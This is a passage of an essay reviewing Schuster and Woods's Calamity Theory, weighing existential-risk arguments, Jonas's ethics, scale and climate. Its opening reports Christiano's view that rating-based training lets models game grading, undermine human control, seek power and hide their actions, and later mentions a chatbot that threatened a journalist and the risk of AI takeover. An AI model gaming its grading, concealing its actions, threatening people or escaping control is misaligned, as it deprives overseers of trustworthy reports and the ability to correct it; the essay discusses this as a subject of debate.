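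His reason is how companies train these systems. Training on human ratings rewards a model for high scores, which it can sometimes get without really helping. Field quotes Hinton's version of the point, that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. As models become more capable, they find more ways to game the grading. In his September statement, Christiano said theorists had long thought that this kind of training might lead AI agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had shown this was more than a theoretical possibility. He told Patel that better grading should help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

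None of this depends on what humanity might become. In the long passages that Wells quotes, Christiano mentions neither posthumans nor future generations. He told his listeners that for most of them an AI accident was the likeliest cause of death. The arithmetic doesn't need the distant future either. If there were only a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that killed half of the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be

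0.01 × 4 billion = 40 million lives.

Christiano added that even if nobody died, a takeover would end "human sovereignty and self-determination". Beauvoir or Sartre could have objected to such a takeover on the same grounds.

Swoboda and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on posthumans. They defend concern about existential risk from AI, but propose that "existential risk" in this debate should mainly mean human extinction, which leaves out the part of Bostrom's definition about lost potential. A person can therefore reject nearly everything else in Bostrom's philosophy and still fear AI.

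Christiano's numbers are less reliable than his reasoning. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Wilkins quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" for the same year, but for a wider range of harms, including collateral damage. These are one expert's judgements about something that has never happened, and Schuster and Woods's complaint about putting numbers on imagined futures applies to them. But his case for acting doesn't depend on precise estimates, since few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance.

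Woods got one such number wrong when he told The Good Robot that "some would argue" AI has a one-in-six chance of driving humans extinct this century. One in six is Ord's estimate for existential catastrophes of every kind, as Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reports, and Ord counts some catastrophes that people would survive. He estimated the risk at one in ten for AI, one in thirty for pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, so AI accounts for more than half of the total. In 2024, Ord said that none of these figures had changed much.

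### Who owns it?

Schuster and Woods are more convincing on the question of who is building AI. They note that no new technology has ever reached everyone equally, and that Bostrom himself thought the first group to build a superintelligence might quickly dominate the world. Transhumanists hope that enhancement will be "widely available", but Schuster and Woods say that corporations control nearly all near-term AI work and have no obligation to serve the public equally.

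Ord, one of the book's main targets, said much the same three years later. He said that training large language models takes so much computing power that the once "quite academic and cautious" AI labs had come to depend on corporate partners, who wanted products quickly and more control over the agenda. In 2023, the race spread to some of the world's largest companies. Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord feared that competition would make it much harder for the labs "to pull the emergency brake".

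The prediction that the first builder will dominate is less certain. Schuster and Woods remark that people might have said the same of nuclear weapons, but the United States kept its monopoly on those for only four years. Christiano thinks the labs' security is too weak to protect a lead, and that China could steal a superintelligence during its development. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their secrets. He thinks the greater danger is that nobody will be in control.

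Woods told The Good Robot that good technology should reduce inequality, and that by many measures inequality has got worse since the rise of the internet. He also suggested that designers look to living things as a model, though he admitted that this could become romantic. This test of inequality works well for deciding who gains from AI, but it would miss the danger that Christiano describes, because an AI system could narrow the gap between rich and poor for years and then escape everyone's control.

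Woods wants to study the ideology of Silicon Valley through what its billionaires fund. That is reasonable, especially since, as he said, some of them sit on the boards of the institutes they fund. But a donor's motives don't show whether a danger is real. Other critics go further and say that talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm they already do. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found little. They note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually played down the risks of their products. They also note that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic AI risks, the reverse of what the critics would expect. They concede that some distraction is possible. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risks.

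The power of the companies is also a problem for Schuster and Woods's own position. They write that there is "no necessary reason" for people to tie themselves and the planet to a superior intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker has said more bluntly that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues agree that the best time to intervene is before a superintelligence exists, but they doubt that people would recognise the moment or cooperate when it came. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, and none of the leading labs joined it.

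## What does the book propose instead, and how have readers responded?

### Heating and the loss of species

Schuster and Woods want to start from ecological damage that is already happening. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they complain that Bostrom considers risks to ecosystems, animals and the planet only when these are "relevant to human and later posthuman flourishing". Their alternative, which they call existential ecology, begins with the fragility that people share with other species.

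Schuster and Woods give global heating as an example, saying that its "growing miseries" would not count for Bostrom as existential risks. Under his definition most of them wouldn't, because droughts and floods could kill many millions of people without killing everyone or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. But his 2002 list of existential risks does include runaway heating, as Schuster acknowledges in *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for CAPAS, a Heidelberg University centre that studies apocalypses. The publisher's summary of Schuster and Woods's book also names runaway warming first among the catastrophes that the field examines.

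The main dispute is over heating that falls short of a runaway greenhouse effect. Someone who ranked dangers only by Ord's estimates would treat AI as a hundred times more dangerous than climate change. That ranking could be accurate about the end of humanity and still be a poor guide for a government dealing with coastal flooding.

Schuster told The Good Robot that very few people in the field mention animal extinction, although it is the obvious place to learn how extinctions happen and what follows from them. He cited the Anishinaabe writer and activist Winona LaDuke, who argues, in his paraphrase, that every animal extinction also involves some human oppression, and that the disappearance of animals is tied in particular to the oppression of Indigenous communities. The American bison fits her argument well, although the species narrowly survived. Hunters killed the great herds in the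 nineteenth century, and the peoples of the Plains lost their main source of food while the United States was taking their land.

The claim does not hold in every case, since the dodo died out on Mauritius, which had no Indigenous people. Schuster and Woods need only the weaker claim that people who study species loss and colonial violence separately will often miss a common cause.

Schuster added that the loss of animals also makes human life more dangerous. This is true, but Bostrom could accept it without changing his position, because it is a reason to value animals for what they do for us. Existential ecology needs a reason to care about animals that would hold even if we could manage without them.

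### From care to a duty

The first step comes from Heidegger, who thought that people care how things go before they reason about it. Schuster and Woods point out that this is true even of careless people, since their lives are bound up with others' whether or not they attend to it. But "care" in this sense only means having a stake in the world. It doesn't make anyone kind, and Heidegger himself supported the Nazis.

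Schuster and Woods acknowledge that care isn't always good. They quote the care theorist María Puig de la Bellacasa, who writes that it "can do good; it can oppress" and thinks the difficulty is finding the right distance from those we care for. People therefore can't work out from an account of care what they owe to a river or to their great-grandchildren.

Schuster and Woods turn to Hans Jonas, a Jewish student of Heidegger's who rebuilt existential philosophy after the Second World War. Jonas thought that evolution had made humans capable of responsibility. Earlier moral philosophers could take the human condition for granted because nobody had the power to change or end it. Nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and genetic engineering gave people that power. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to ensure that responsibility itself continues to exist, which means leaving a habitable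 world with people in it. One of his rules is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

He limited the duty, arguing that we don't owe future people perfection, immortality or the largest possible number of happy lives. He distrusted the way technology seemed to drift towards utopia without anyone choosing it. He also thought that "only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible". Schuster and Woods take from him a ban on making permanent decisions about the human condition on behalf of later generations, and they extend it to animals.

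This is the most useful idea in the chapter. Jonas gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10¹⁶. But his rule has a consequence that Schuster and Woods don't discuss. If the duty is to keep responsible beings in existence, a war that kills 99 per cent of people doesn't breach it, but one that kills everyone does. Jonas therefore gives total extinction a special status, much as Bostrom does. A genocide that leaves most of humanity alive doesn't breach this particular duty either, though both Jonas and Bostrom could condemn it on other grounds.

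Another of Jonas's rules requires a future "mankind worthy of the human name", which means somebody would have to decide who was worthy. Schuster and Woods quote this rule without comment, even though they object when Bostrom treats intelligence as the thing worth saving.

Jonas's argument still puts humans at the centre, because it rests on a capacity that he thinks we have and other animals mostly lack. To correct for this, Schuster and Woods draw on Deborah Bird Rose, who wrote about extinction in the context of reconciliation between Indigenous people and settlers in Australia. In *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011), she described an "ecological existentialism" in which people and other species are kin who shape one another, with no final goal and "no deus ex machina to rescue us". Rose agreed with earlier existentialists that nobody gives us a purpose, but she thought we face that situation alongside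 other creatures.

Rose's view doesn't give us a way to settle conflicts between those creatures. The malaria parasite is as entangled with us as any dog, but few people would hesitate to wipe it out. Her view may still explain why that decision should trouble us a little.

### Why accept death at all?

Ray Brassier thinks the end of the universe already cancels the meaning we find in things, but he still wants people to remake themselves. He calls his position Left Prometheanism, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, and contrasts it with Bostrom's, which he places on the political right. He wants technology to serve justice and end scarcity and suffering.

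He rejects the idea of a "fragile equilibrium" between what we are given and what we make of it, and asks what is "reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death as ineluctable facts". Existential ecology needs an answer to this, because smallpox was also once a given and has since been eradicated.

Schuster and Woods reply that Brassier can't consistently make the project compulsory, since he holds that the universe has no purpose and reason offers no consolation. That shows only that people may decline, so Brassier can still recommend it. They also say that he still puts human interests first and is relatively unconcerned about the destruction of nature, though they don't claim that nature should stay pristine.

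The book's argument about mistakes is stronger. Technology strong enough to remake human life might escape everyone's control, and people would then be unable to revise what they had done. In the book's words, we might make ourselves "unfixable and uncontrollable and unreasonable". This is a reason to oppose changes that nobody can undo, but not a treatment for ageing that people could stop taking. The argument is also very close to Bostrom's own fear about superintelligence.

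Schuster and Woods attack Brassier's science about the end of the universe. They accuse him of treating a speculative branch of cosmology as absolute on the basis of two scientific references, and they mention physicists such as Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok, who have proposed a universe that goes through cycles. They wrongly say that the theory of cosmic inflation relies on the inevitability of heat death. Inflation is a hypothesis about a burst of expansion in the first fraction of a second after the Big Bang, while the prediction of heat death comes from the laws of thermodynamics and the universe's current expansion. A cyclic universe wouldn't obviously help us, because whatever lived in one cycle might not survive into the next.

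They missed an easier criticism of the Brassier passage they quote, which contains an arithmetic error. Brassier puts the end at "one trillion, trillion, trillion" years from now and writes this as 10¹⁷²⁸. A trillion is 10¹², so a trillion trillion trillion is 10³⁶. He seems to have multiplied the exponents (12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728) instead of adding them.

Neither number affects the philosophical question, so Schuster and Woods didn't need to dispute the physics. Existentialists already hold that a life can matter even though it ends. If that is true of a person, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be true of a species or a galaxy. Schuster and Woods come close to this view when they write that planetary life already has its own exhaustion built into it. But they end the chapter by suggesting that critics might use physics and cosmology to make "new ontologies and mystical practices", which is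 a strange conclusion to an argument for a politics of shared burdens.

### A hundred thousand years

Schuster and Woods also suggest, more practically, that people would do better to frame political theories around "arbitrary, midlength timescales" than around "safeguarding humanity", which has no end date. Their example is the hundred thousand years in *Into Eternity*, Michael Madsen's documentary about a nuclear waste store in Finland. They admit this departs from Jonas, who wanted a habitable world "through all future time".

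Woods (2022) discusses the same film in an essay he wrote alone, *Scale Critique for the Anthropocene, Part Two*. He considers it alongside the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and asks how well a story's timeframe fits the material process it describes. This makes it likelier that he wrote the passage on timescales in *Calamity Theory*. It also suggests that "arbitrary" was the wrong word. Plutonium-239, one of the long-lived materials in spent nuclear fuel, loses half its atoms about every 24,000 years, so about 6 per cent would remain after a hundred thousand years. A storage plan on that scale therefore reflects a physical process. Woods thinks such limits counteract the "timelessness" of what he calls ideologies of extinction.

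A shorter horizon also changes Bostrom's arithmetic, although less than one might expect. With a billion people alive at a time and a century for each life, a hundred thousand years would hold

10⁹ people × 1,000 centuries = 10¹² lives.

Lowering the risk by one in a hundred million would then be worth ten thousand lives instead of a hundred million. But lowering it by a full percentage point would still be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Anyone who accepts the method will still give extinction enormous weight, so an objection to the timescale can't replace Schuster and Woods's objection to the method itself.

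Woods had been thinking about scale for years before the book. *Scale Critique for the Anthropocene* (Woods, 2014) begins with *Powers of Ten*, a short film by Charles and Ray Eames in which the camera appears to zoom smoothly from a picnic out to the galaxies and then down into an atom. Woods thinks the smoothness is misleading because different physical constraints apply at different sizes, which he calls scale variance.

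In a standard example from biology, an ant that grew a hundred times longer and kept its shape would collapse. Its weight would increase a millionfold but the cross-section of its legs only ten-thousandfold, so each part of the leg would bear a hundred times the load.

Scale variance also lies behind Woods's objection to treating the whole species as one actor. What is true of one person needn't be true of eight billion, so he attributes climate change to "terraforming assemblages" of humans, other species and technical systems. (To terraform a planet is to alter it so that it suits life.)

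Bostrom's talk of humanity's "potential" and "technological maturity" treats the species like a child who will grow up, but a species isn't a person. Nobody in particular has this potential or will decide what to do with it. This gives critics of existential risk a sharper objection than most of those in *Calamity Theory*, but it doesn't work against extinction itself, because a species can die out without being a single agent.

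Woods has kept working on scale and climate since the book. In 2023 he published a theory of climate fiction, *Genre at Earth Magnitude*, which Shields cites in *From Climate Model to Climate Fiction* on whether such fiction is a genre. His Berlin lecture, *Scale Critique and the Subject of Technoscience* (2025), discussed computer models of the climate, which divide the air into a grid and time into steps. These models can only estimate clouds smaller than a grid cell, so the choice of resolution affects what scientists can see. He argued that earlier theorists of scale had questioned everything except the observer. According to the lecture's notes, he is finishing a book on the concepts of the ecosystem and the Earth system, and wants scientists and humanities scholars to talk to each other "for the sake of anti-capitalist climate politics".

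### What would sharing the planet involve?

Schuster and Woods "readily admit" that existential thought alone won't stop catastrophes. They argue that care for one another, together with technology that helps people live together, has made recent disasters such as the COVID-19 pandemic easier to survive. They see no need for people to become transhuman first.

Schuster and Woods mainly propose that the only way to truly reduce existential risks may be to "convince everyone to share the planet", including its burdens as well as its benefits. They do not specify the institutions this would require, but they say people would need new forms of democracy and perhaps "a kind of planetary government". Schuster told The Good Robot that there would be several such forms and that the result would not just be the United Nations.

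Schuster gave a good example of what is missing now. He had heard a well-known existential risk scholar, whom he didn't name, suggest that people might need to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. Many volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and Schuster heard nothing about asking them. Leaving them out is hard to defend, but it is also hard to say what asking them should involve. An island with the power to refuse could deny relief to millions of people in hotter countries, but without that power the consultation might be a formality.

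The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is one partial success to build on. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and richer countries later paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined. This looks a good deal like sharing benefits and burdens, and it happened without a world government or a new kind of human being. But it depended on substitutes for the chemicals and a fairly small number of manufacturers, and it took years to work.

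Deliberate attacks are a harder case. Schuster and Woods reject the proposal, which they attribute to Bostrom and others, to stop would-be attackers with pervasive surveillance and perhaps a benevolent authoritarian government. They doubt that it would catch everyone, and they say it would create existential risks of its own. They also reject the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's suggestion that biomedical treatment could make people, and men in particular, behave better. These worries are reasonable, but persuasion would miss more people than surveillance would. If a single person with an engineered virus could kill billions, convincing nearly everyone to share the planet would not be enough.

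Schuster and Woods are more convincing about war between states, where fewer people have to agree. They write that the only way to win an all-out war is to stay out of it, and governments can make staying out more attractive.

Fast-moving technology is the most difficult test for existential ecology. Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and nobody is going to build a planetary democracy in that time. Schuster suggested on the podcast that AI would go well if the systems themselves practised consent and participation. He may be right, but the makers of an AI system that reliably sought people's consent would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem. In the short run, existential ecology can offer a demand that companies get the public's agreement before they take such risks. Cremer and Kemp's call to democratise the field has a similar aim.

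### Reviews, a restatement and a rival

Mark Bould, a professor of film and literature, reviewed *Calamity Theory* for *American Literary History*. His review, *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory* (Bould, 2023), begins with rising carbon dioxide, exhausted soils, new viruses, and spending on borders and armies that far exceeds spending on the climate. In the opening paragraph he writes that "the sixth extinction continues apace" and doesn't mention AI. He evidently approached the book through its ecological side.

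Booksellers promote the book with the phrase "slender but essential", which comes from the same journal's ALH Online Review. This is high praise, but from a field whose members were already likely to share the authors' suspicion of Silicon Valley.

A reviewer in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective discussed the book's philosophy, calling its use of existentialism against Bostrom "fruitful" and "the irony at its heart" the most interesting thing about it. The reviewer also described the word "existential", shared by existentialism and existential risk, as a coincidence, which would make Bostrom's silence about its history less strange than Schuster and Woods thought.

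Dejan Grba drew on the book in his 2025 criticism of the AI industry, so the book has also reached people who write about technology and art.

In his restatement for CAPAS, Schuster is more generous to Bostrom than the book is. He writes that Bostrom "certainly has been right" to say that these risks need urgent study and should matter at every level of decision-making. But he objects to Bostrom's method, which he thinks favours spectacular disasters with technological rescues and neglects the everyday work of living together. He asks whether people can think about the apocalypse "without thinking apocalyptically", and recommends consultation, consent and criticism as ways of both studying and preventing disasters.

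He also distinguishes ecological infrastructure, such as renewable energy, bicycles and clean water, from ecological methods, such as fairness and collaboration, and says we need both. He ends with the modest claim that people will make the world safer if they have time to take part in decisions and aren't exhausted. This claim is more plausible than planetary government, and someone could test it by comparing how well different communities cope with floods or epidemics.

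The best-known critic of longtermism is the philosopher Émile Torres, who once defended it. Torres published the essay *Against Longtermism* in the magazine Aeon in October 2021, the month that *Calamity Theory* came out. Like Schuster and Woods, Torres objects to Bostrom's astronomical sums, his remark about "mere ripples" and the influence of technology billionaires. But Torres also makes the more alarming charge that longtermism is a dangerous ideology, because people who believe in a vast future could use it to excuse terrible acts in the present. Torres later argued with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements form a single bundle with roots in eugenics. Schuster and Woods touch on the ranking of lives but don't attempt such a history.

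They also differ over what would be wrong with extinction. In the 2023 book *Human Extinction*, Torres is sympathetic to the view that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths of the people who go through it. On that view, if everyone alive freely decided to have no children and the last generation grew old in comfort, nobody would have done anything wrong. Schuster and Woods adopt Jonas's view that such a generation would have failed in its most basic duty, which puts them closer to Bostrom than to Torres on this point.
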